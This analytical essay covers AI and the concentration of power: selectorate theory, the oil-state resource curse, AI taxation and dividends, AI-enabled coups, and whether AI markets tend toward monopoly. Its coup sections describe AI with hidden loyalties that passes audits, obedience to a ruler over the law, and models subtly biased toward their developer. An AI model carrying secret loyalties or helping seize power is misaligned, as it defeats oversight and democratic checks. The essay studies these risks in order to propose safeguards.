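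Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or well-paid posts, which only those supporters receive, or with public goods, such as clean water and safe streets, which benefit everyone. A leader with $1 billion to spend could give 1,000 supporters $1 million each. If the leader needed 10 million supporters, the same money would come to $100 each, and most of them would probably prefer a billion dollars' worth of roads and hospitals. So leaders who need many supporters tend to govern better, even if they are no kinder than dictators.

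How much a leader must give supporters to keep them loyal also depends on the size of the coalition relative to the selectorate. If the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, a supporter who helps a challenger into office has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the next coalition. When that chance is one in a thousand, supporters stay loyal for modest rewards, and the leader can keep more of the money.

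This theory applies easily to AI if the leader is a dictator. A dictator who needs 100,000 soldiers and police officers to stay in power has to keep them reasonably content. If machines supervised by 1,000 technicians could do the same work, the same budget could pay each technician a hundred times as much to stay loyal.

The theory is much less alarming about democracies, where the size of the winning coalition depends on the electoral rules and people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Automation alone gives an elected leader no reason to neglect the majority. For that to happen, somebody would have to change the rules, rig the elections or ignore the results. Today a leader who tried this would risk officials refusing to help, soldiers refusing to shoot and workers shutting the country down. AI could remove these obstacles without anyone intending it, though it would also make a deliberate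 seizure of power easier. The dispute about democracies is therefore largely about whether citizens would keep their voting rights once governments needed nothing from them but their votes.

### What oil has done to democracy

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this argument, because their governments have needed their citizens' taxes less than most governments do. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 on democracy. He examined whether countries that relied more on oil exports had lower scores five years later, after allowing for income, earlier score, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership.

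A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on democracy than it otherwise would have. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the rentier argument, since farming employs many people and gives the government less money directly.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross's model implies that a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. He saw no visible damage to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Ross suggested that governments with oil can tax people less, so people demand less say in government, and that they can also buy off opponents or spend more on repression. He added that growth based on oil may fail to bring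 the social changes that usually help democracy. The link between taxes and demands for a say is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little sign that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy.

A deeper problem is that countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that his oil result was no longer statistically significant when he tried this. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used this method on data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

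Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it, and the difference remains when each country is compared with itself over time. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that the count of 53 states had no comparison group. Many oil states became more democratic, but other states progressed further.

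Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied a good deal between regions and institutions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, say the question is unresolved and that most studies measure oil income badly. Some of the more persuasive evidence comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* covers 36 countries whose output had peaked and finds that, fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were on average about nine percentage points above trend.

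Together, these studies make it fairly likely that oil income has helped dictators survive since about 1980, but they give much less reason to think that it destroys established democracies. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared each of 12 countries with a weighted blend of countries that had similar histories but no oil boom. Oil reduced democracy in most of the 12 in the long run, but not in those that were already highly democratic. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll likewise find that Guyana's recent oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the resource curse theory predicts, though the effects may take longer to appear.

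Norway is the best-known exception. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable civil service with little corruption. It put the proceeds into a national fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine admire this but doubt that many countries could copy it. Norway is an encouraging precedent for established democracies, but Norwegians still do the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army. No oil state has ever been able to manage without its people to the extent described in the argument about AI, so their record can't show how a democracy would fare if it no longer needed its citizens.

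Oil states are also weaker evidence for the prediction that people would become poor. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950 and found that incomes and education rose and fewer infants died, even as democratic institutions weakened. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, wrongly says that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

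How well a resource-rich state treats its citizens can depend heavily on its rulers. Eibl and Hertog report in *From Rents to Welfare* that Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman's rulers to the subversive movements that threatened them in the 1960s and 1970s, which gave them a reason to buy popular support.

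A comfortable population that can't remove its rulers is therefore at least as plausible as a destitute one. But Drago and Laine point out that a regime that grants benefits because it fears revolt can withdraw them once that fear is gone. They expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts much less threatening.

### Votes, pensions and taxes

The simplest objection to the argument is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. A majority without wages would have a strong reason to elect a government that taxed AI heavily. Democracies already support millions of people who don't work. Pensioners pay relatively little tax and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians hesitate to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. This hesitation is what selectorate theory would predict, and it is strong evidence against the idea that governments look after only those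 who bring in money.

Pensions show that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs, but they are weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works. Pensioners have children who work and pay taxes, and most workers expect to draw a pension themselves one day. The police officers and soldiers who would have to enforce an unpopular government's orders come from the same families. Other people's work therefore still protects pensioners' votes, and no democracy has yet had to manage without that protection.

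Taxing AI would also require governments to rebuild their tax systems. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) points out that governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 15%. The government collects 24% of national income. If the workers' share falls to 20% and tax rates stay the same, it collects 18%, and the economy has to grow by a third to keep revenue where it was. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that displaced workers no longer pay payroll taxes and that AI systems don't owe any.

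An automated economy might therefore leave a government short of money before making it independent of its citizens. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect dictators only once governments, rather than foreign companies, collected the profits. Similarly, if AI companies keep most of their profits, governments will still need other taxpayers and may also have to bargain with a few very rich companies.

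Countries without leading AI companies are in an especially difficult position. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models how Britain might tax foreign AI providers. In the model, a tax on data centres raises less as companies move their computers abroad, but a tax on the value of AI used in Britain avoids this loss. The second tax still raises less than it appears to, because companies respond by supplying less AI. It also works only while they want to sell to Britain.

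*Position* recommends taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and passing the law before governments lose their incentive to care for citizens. The advice about timing is sensible, but the tax would not remove the incentive problem. A government that lived on a token tax would be a rentier state, with revenue from AI instead of oil. The tax could support people who no longer earn wages, but it would not stop the government from keeping the money.

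### Citizens' dividends and public stakes in AI

Several proposals are meant to give citizens a firmer claim on income from AI. A citizens' dividend is a regular, equal payment to everyone, financed by a tax or a public fund. A government could also buy shares in AI companies and, rather than hand them out as Trammell suggests, keep them in a national fund like Norway's. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) surveys work on these ideas, including Le Grand's proposal to give every citizen a stake in companies and Corneo's for a state fund that redistributes the returns on capital. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, want the public to receive equity in fast-growing AI businesses that have benefited from publicly funded research.

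Some leaders of AI companies have endorsed similar ideas. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wants governments to tax capital and use the money to "directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that a large basic income might be only a small part of the solution.

All of these schemes would spread income, but they would affect power very differently. Imas's worry about monthly payments also applies to dividends, as Alaska's experience shows. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that the payment depended on the legislature's annual budget, like other spending. The only remedy Alaskans had left was to vote the politicians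 out.

A government fund that held voting shares in an AI company would let officials influence how the company used its models. That might help a democracy restrain the company, but it would also give a government determined to stay in power another way to do so. Non-voting shares would avoid this danger but leave the company's managers in charge. If citizens owned the shares individually, they would have the property rights that Imas values, but millions of small shareholders rarely act together, and poorer ones would be the first to sell.

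Drago and Laine think people need more than income. They want people to go on producing things that others need, so they favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them. In the longer run, they want everyone to have AI systems that answer to them personally, along with stronger democratic institutions. This could preserve people's bargaining power for as long as a person with AI can do something that AI alone cannot. After that, a personal AI system would be one more piece of capital, and someone with a thousand times as much computing power could do far more. The vote would again be most people's main protection, so it is important to secure public stakes and reliable institutions while governments still need their citizens for more than votes.

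## The argument that a small group could take control using an AI workforce

A vote protects people only if somebody carries out its result. South Korea came close to losing that protection in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to parliament. Some members climbed fences to get in, and within hours parliament had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It said parliament had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

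In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a check on power, the need to persuade other people to help. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a few people, or even one, could seize a country without that help. The systems would put less than full effort into carrying out orders only if someone had trained them to.

The argument has the same structure as a more familiar one about AI takeover, in which people build superhuman AI that has its own aims and seizes power for itself. Davidson and colleagues instead describe AI that seizes power for a small group that controls it. They consider the two dangers comparable in importance.

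Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Any of these workers can leak information, stall or resign, so leaders have to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable.

Some coups have needed very few people. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. They succeeded because everyone else stood aside. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best move depends on what the other officers do. Plotters can win if they stop their opponents from coordinating. An AI workforce could help them do that, and could also supply force if some opponents fought back.

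### Obedient machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

A government could train its military AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. Officers in many democracies swear to uphold a constitution and have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. A system trained only to obey its commander would not be trained to refuse them. The government could do this openly, because obedience to the commander looks like ordinary military discipline.

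Governments may automate their forces before they have decided which orders the machines should refuse. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Cotra compares the pressure to automate to the police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. She expects every military will eventually depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 30% chance that, by 2030, a G20 country would field a lethal weapon that needs no human decision.

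Dictators have another reason to automate. They have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and capable ones, because a general who can win wars can also lead a coup. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), Gunitsky, who studies authoritarian politics, writes that AI seems to offer dictators both loyalty and capability. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

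An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. It would behave normally and pass its tests while serving someone who had influenced its training. If the developer sold the system to a government, that person could gain influence inside its army without holding any office.

Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours says these objectives are very basic and easy to detect. It is uncertain whether more sophisticated ones would stay hidden. Testers can study a model's behaviour in many situations and examine its internal workings, and unusual training data might reveal a scheme. But a developer might not give testers enough access, and if it were far ahead, others might not have AI good enough to check its systems. A secretly loyal system that helped to build its successors could also pass its loyalty on to them.

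AI without special loyalty to anyone could still be dangerous if only a few people could use the most capable systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about systems with superhuman ability in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. A few executives or officials with sole access to such a system would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else could hire and that would not report their wrongdoing.

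These risks reinforce one another. Exclusive access makes hidden loyalties harder for outsiders to find, and those loyalties could let a group that leads in AI research take control of an army. A company with the most capable systems but no authority over soldiers could also work with a head of government, who has that authority but probably lacks the skills to build or alter the systems.

Taking over one government falls far short of controlling the world. Davidson and colleagues think that someone who wanted to control the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI, which they expect to be the United States. The rest of the world would then face a state that had the strongest AI and no one inside it able to object.

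Such a regime could also last longer than earlier dictatorships, many of which ended when the dictator died, the army changed sides or a foreign power intervened. 80,000 Hours points out that AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. Automated forces would not change sides on their own, and a state that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies strong enough to threaten it.

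### Gaining control without a coup

Power could also become extremely concentrated while every institution stayed in place. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which supplies the security systems and AI advisers for an American government council. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival, but the council's economic models predict collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers, which are supplied by the two merging companies, tell them it serves the national interest.

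The story combines several routes to power. One is lobbying, which AI could tailor to each legislator, including offers of money and superhuman help with the next campaign. A developer could also bias its models' advice toward the company's interests, either deliberately or through careless training. A slight bias would be hard to notice in any single conversation but could still shift public opinion if millions of people relied on the same model.

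Secrecy would also help such a group, since people can't oppose what they don't know about. Companies and officials seeking power have reason to hide what their AI systems can do. Even well-meaning ones may struggle to explain it without revealing information that others could misuse.

Courts, elections and legislatures are also slow. Hadshar said in an interview, according to Qureshi's summary, that checks and balances evolved "to work at human speeds" and may not carry over to AI. A law that takes two years to pass is little use against a company whose systems change every few months. Only people with the best AI might then understand events quickly enough to influence them.

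In Hadshar's fuller account for 80,000 Hours, the population is comfortable but powerless, as in some oil states. Elections continue, and voters choose whoever offers them the best material benefits, but a small group decides foreign policy, directs investment and shapes what people believe.

Researchers know less about these routes than about coups. 80,000 Hours calls interference with people's understanding the least well-studied part of its case, and doubts that it would lead to extreme power concentration by itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong tentatively guesses that subtle manipulation by a secretly loyal AI would raise the odds of a chief executive becoming dictator by at most ten times, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. But that guess is about a single person taking over the world. Manipulation would have to achieve much less to help a company escape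 regulation, and a company that kept escaping it could gain a great deal of power over time.

### How likely do researchers think it is?

The pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates how likely a very small group is to take control of humanity's future in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026). Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), includes the team's guesses about a single chief executive. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, including power centralization, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

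| Source | Outcome | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | about 23% | Superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers |
| nonplus | The same, by routes involving only company leaders | about 8% | The same |
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | 2% to 20% | AI does not itself take over |
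| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralization by late 2030 | more than 10% | Governments and companies take practical precautions |

The 23% figure is one person's structured judgement. It combines overall gut estimates with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. It applies only if superintelligence is built this century and made obedient. Someone who saw a 60% chance of the first and, if that happened, a 50% chance of the second would put the chance of both at 30%. The 23% would then add about 7 percentage points to the overall risk.

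Heads of government are involved in more than half of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader allying with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for much less because, as nonplus argues, their own government could notice them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

Kastner's story depends on more assumptions than the team's guesses. In the story, one company has a commanding lead, its chief executive wants power, developers can give AI the goals they intend, and nobody can confidently check what goals an AI has. Kastner admits that the last two assumptions are in tension, because it is hard to be sure of instilling a goal that one can't check. The team's guesses cover only individuals and would be higher if they included small groups.

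The 8% for company leaders falls within the AI Futures Project's range, but this is weak confirmation. Forethought, a research organization, published both the report on AI-enabled coups and the post containing the 8%. Kastner drew heavily on that report and thanks all three of its authors for comments. People who think the danger is negligible are also less likely to spend months studying it.

The 2026 survey had a much broader panel. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts expected power centralization to be among the five most harmful risks of the next five years. Even with precautions, they gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

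But "catastrophe" could mean the worldwide collapse of democracy, more than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, so an expert could give a high figure while thinking a world dictatorship almost impossible. Saeri and colleagues warn that their numbers summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

Nobody can check these estimates against experience, because no one has ever used AI to take over a country. The estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for judging the overall risk. If nonplus is even roughly right about heads of government, precautions aimed only at AI companies would leave most of the danger in place.

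### Reasons to doubt that a takeover would succeed

Mature democracies almost never have coups, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that they rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. Davidson and his co-authors explain this record by arguing that seizing power in a democracy has required the cooperation of many people, most of whom don't want to help. If that is the main reason coups are rare, the record is weak evidence about a country whose army no longer needs soldiers. It is still good evidence about the next few years, while people make up most of every army and can refuse orders, as South Korean soldiers did.

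AI may also need more human helpers than the argument implies. Gunitsky, who developed this objection with the security expert Bruce Schneier, points out that engineers have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems, and that a ruler can't judge such technical work. He and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards, who sometimes chose the next emperor. The Russian government has already given technical workers special treatment, deferring their conscription and subsidizing their mortgages when specialists began to leave the country in 2022.

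Rulers who rent AI from abroad depend on foreigners as well. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre that is central to the Emirates' AI plans. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. A regime that had automated its security forces with rented models would have to worry about a similar shutdown.

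Autocrats use much of today's AI for surveillance, but they still need people to make arrests. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still protests in the streets.

These objections are strong against predictions that current AI will make dictators secure, but weaker against predictions about a future AI workforce that could maintain itself and make arrests. Gunitsky limits the claim about engineers to the foreseeable future. Even before such a workforce exists, selectorate theory implies that a ruler could keep a few hundred engineers loyal for far less money than 100,000 soldiers, though some of the engineers might decide to take power themselves.

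A president, a legislature, the courts and rival companies would also resist, because they would all lose if one group took control, and together they have far more resources than any AI company. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability, so a plotter at one of them would face opponents with similar tools. This opposition is probably the best protection today, but it depends on rivals noticing in time and on no developer gaining a large lead. People in power have also often joined a likely winner instead of fighting.

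A would-be dictator also has to trust the AI. Kastner notes that AI loyal to a chief executive would look the same from outside as AI that was using the chief executive and planned to betray them later. The fear of betrayal might deter some people, and 80,000 Hours adds that it would slow the spread of AI through the economy. But this fear deters careful people more than reckless ones, and it would fade as developers got better at making AI do what they intend. Progress against AI takeover could therefore make a takeover by people more tempting. The AI Futures Project expects that if making AI obedient proved so hard that governments had to coordinate a slowdown, officials would be watching the companies closely enough to make a chief executive's takeover less likely.

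Some people might welcome concentration of power because it could protect against other dangers. A single developer with no competitors would have no reason to skimp on safety to win a race. If only one group had AI that could help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it. A world with one dominant country would also have no wars between great powers.

80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that concentrating power would reduce other AI risks overall, and leaves the question open. It argues that regulation, international agreements and better technical methods could reduce the same risks without giving anyone so much power. The benefits of having no rivals would also come only after one group had won, and the race before then would be more dangerous because competitors would know that the winner might rule everyone else.

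### Shared access, lawful AI and audits

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the old checks in new forms. Shared access would keep a few people from having capabilities that nobody else could match. 80,000 Hours suggests making the best AI widely available where this is safe and otherwise giving it to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. A legislature with equally good AI could check a ministry's forecasts for bias or test a new military system. But developers want to restrict exactly the kind of model that can find weaknesses in an army's software. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI could not affect the whole army.

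Law-following AI would restore a workforce's ability to refuse illegal orders. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law even when ordered to break it, much as an officer should. This would directly block an attempt to ignore an election. It would do less against a leader who changed the law first, and nothing against lobbying or biased advice that was legal. It would also fail if the people in charge could retrain the system, so it needs other safeguards to protect the training process.

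Audits are meant to catch an AI system's hidden loyalties before deployment. 80,000 Hours cites an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could question the model but not see its training data or internal workings, failed. The result is encouraging for auditors who have enough access, but the hidden objective was to please flawed graders, and nobody had designed it to withstand a determined search.

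The company's executives would also have to accept limits. The AI Futures Project calls for tamper-proof oversight of everyone at AI companies, in place before AI systems can conceal their goals. It would also hold the powerful models that companies use internally to the same published rules as the models they sell. Tighter security would make it harder to change a model secretly, though 80,000 Hours notes that it would also slow the spread of AI to others. Whistleblower protection would help employees report problems that the technical checks miss.

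As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on this problem and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. It also warns that publicity could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas, or by prompting rivals to seize power first because they expect others to.

The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to stop an AI company's chief executive from making AI loyal to them personally, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. The problem is harder when the government's own leader is the danger, because more government control over AI companies would then only help that leader. People the leader cannot dismiss, such as judges and opposition legislators, would therefore also need the right to inspect the government's AI systems.

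## The argument that competition will spread the gains

Having several AI developers of similar strength makes it harder for any one of them to seize power and could also spread the income from AI. When companies sell nearly the same thing, none can charge much more than its costs, so most of the benefit goes to customers. This argument fails if the market for AI models can support only one seller, as some economists and legal scholars expect.

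### Why AI might be a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is that, however two firms divide the output,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap, so one firm can easily end up able to supply the whole market for less than two could. If training costs F and each answer costs c, one firm that supplies Q answers spends F + cQ. Two firms that split those answers spend 2F + cQ in total, because each has to train a model. The larger firm also spreads its training cost over more answers, so it can charge prices at which the smaller one would lose money.

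Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly for this reason. They also pointed to shortages of chips, data and skilled researchers, and to the advantages of being first. The most capable models could be useful in almost every industry, so their developers might compete for the whole economy. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier. In a 2025 paper that Akimitsu considers the most rigorous economic work of its kind, they again found a structural tendency toward concentration.

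The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman add that a popular model generates more conversations, which its developer can train on, and the improved model attracts more users. Social networks grew through a similar loop, called a network effect. The two scholars want governments to act early, because a company that had already won the market would be better able to resist regulation.

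### How fast followers could prevent a monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that a company can avoid most of the cost of training by waiting. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. DeepSeek also published the model, so anyone could copy it. Goldstein and Salib call this strategy of waiting "fast following", and they expect it to continue indefinitely.

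Critics objected that the $5 million figure left out the cost of the research DeepSeek needed to make training so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research costs too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again.

They cite Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months and, in a footnote, that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. Together these trends imply that a follower L months behind pays 2^(−L/4) times what the leader is spending now. Half of that exponent arises because the older model being copied was cheaper to train, and the other half comes from better training methods.

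| Months behind | Cost when the leader spends $1 billion | Cost when the leader spends $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 | $350 million | $3.5 billion |
| 12 | $125 million | $1.25 billion |
| 24 | $16 million | $160 million |

The discount is large, but the cost of staying one year behind rises at the same rate as the leader's cost, which on these trends goes from $1 billion to $10 billion in a little over two years. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so that a late rival can soon build the same line for very little. The comparison fits customers who are satisfied with last year's model, but it fits less well if most of them keep wanting the newest.

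Their next argument is that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. A model's error falls as a power law of the computing power used to train it:

error ∝ (computing power)^(−α)

If α is 0.05, a developer that uses ten times as much computing power reduces the error by only about 11%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing budget would therefore have a model with only slightly higher training error. But that small difference may matter a lot to a customer. If the better model can finish a week of programming and the cheaper one gets stuck on the third day, the customer may be willing to pay several times as much for the better one.

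Goldstein and Salib also think the argument about user data is out of date. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them to predict more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developer strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Progress then depends on building good virtual environments for models to practice in, and an extra million users adds little. Training too much on what users like can even be harmful, as OpenAI found when one of its models began to flatter people.

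This answers the comparison with social networks well, but it answers the argument about costs less well. A developer pays for a practice environment once, no matter how many customers the developer has, so environments add to fixed costs. Developers that are behind can avoid some of that expense by training on a stronger model's answers, as the makers of Alpaca, an early open model, did.

Customers also see differences between the models. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one model for programming and another for mathematics. New companies have overtaken established ones before. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the transformer, the invention on which today's language models are based, yet OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead of it. They did so partly with investment from other technology giants, so the market was open mainly to entrants who could attract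 very rich backers.

### How many developers the market can support

Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. In their example, a company spends $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, and earns more than $10 billion.

This market is still a natural monopoly by the formal definition, because one company could serve it for $6 billion, while two would spend a total of $7 billion. Goldstein and Salib point out that a second factory makes sense once the first has reached capacity, but a trained model has no such limit. Its owner can copy it onto more chips without training it again.

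They have a stronger case that the waste is small. Two companies would cost about 17% more than one, and customers might well accept that to have a choice of supplier. The $5 billion left over after running costs would pay for five training runs, so five companies could survive at those prices. But price competition would reduce that number. If it cut prices by a quarter, only $2.5 billion would be left, enough for two companies.

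OpenAI's results were much worse than the example suggests. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mostly to investment in research and growth. They may be right, but a developer that must keep investing to stay near the frontier has fixed costs far above the price of one training run.

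### The market in late 2026

Sales have kept pace with training costs. If the cost of a frontier training run has doubled every eight months since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a run would now cost about $5 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion a year at that rate. The training run would cost about 7% of that annual revenue, a slightly smaller share than in Goldstein and Salib's example.

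The two best-known developers have very different finances. Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion. Its stock market filing shows an $80.7 billion net loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

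These results favour Goldstein and Salib in one respect. Anthropic was once much smaller than OpenAI and now earns two thirds more, which would be surprising in a market that locks in its leader. OpenAI's sales have also stopped growing for now. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that their annual rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier.

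But followers have not taken the leaders' customers. Both companies' revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters, even though customers could have switched to capable open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models drew most of the activity on OpenRouter in July, so cheap models can win a large share of use on one platform while customers elsewhere keep spending more on the best ones.

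Prices are harder to interpret. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in early 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. But a newer model may use many more tokens on each task, so the cost of a task can fall much less than the price of a token.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its market value came close to $2 trillion on the first day, according to *$6 Trillion Gone in Five Days* (Waters, 2026). If Anthropic kept 1% of its revenue as profit, about what a grocery chain keeps, that value would be roughly 3,000 times its yearly profit at current sales. Investors must have expected much higher margins, enormous growth, or both.

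### Where the profit would go if models became cheap

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which competition spreads the gains from AI. World output grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times today's level. Four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition from rivals and fast followers holds their margins to 1%, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Their combined profits are 0.06% of world output. Investors do badly while everyone else benefits, and wealth inequality may even fall.

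The four companies would still spend $39.6 trillion a year. Goldstein and Salib assume that prices roughly cover the cost of energy and computing power, so most of that money would go to whoever owned the power stations, chips and data centres. They acknowledge that a supplier with market power could capture the gains. Even if no supplier had a monopoly, this spending would be income for owners of capital, as Trammell and Patel expect.

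Chip makers are currently doing best. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was more than four times that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and it keeps far more of each dollar as profit. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) compares Nvidia to merchants selling picks and shovels in a gold rush, who could profit steadily even when the miners lost everything.

Some monopoly suppliers can't take a large share of the income. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If chips make up half the cost of running a model, a 20% rise in chip prices makes it 10% more expensive to run. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that doubling its price would barely make the chip more expensive. China can use gallium to stop production, but it can't collect much of the income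 from AI by raising gallium's price, whereas Nvidia can by raising the price of its chips.

Akimitsu also cites a result that the economist Joseph Spengler published in 1950. When a product passes through a chain of monopolists, each adds its own markup, and customers pay more than they would if one company owned the whole chain. Competition between model developers removes only the developers' markup, so customers still pay the markups of the chip designer and its manufacturer.

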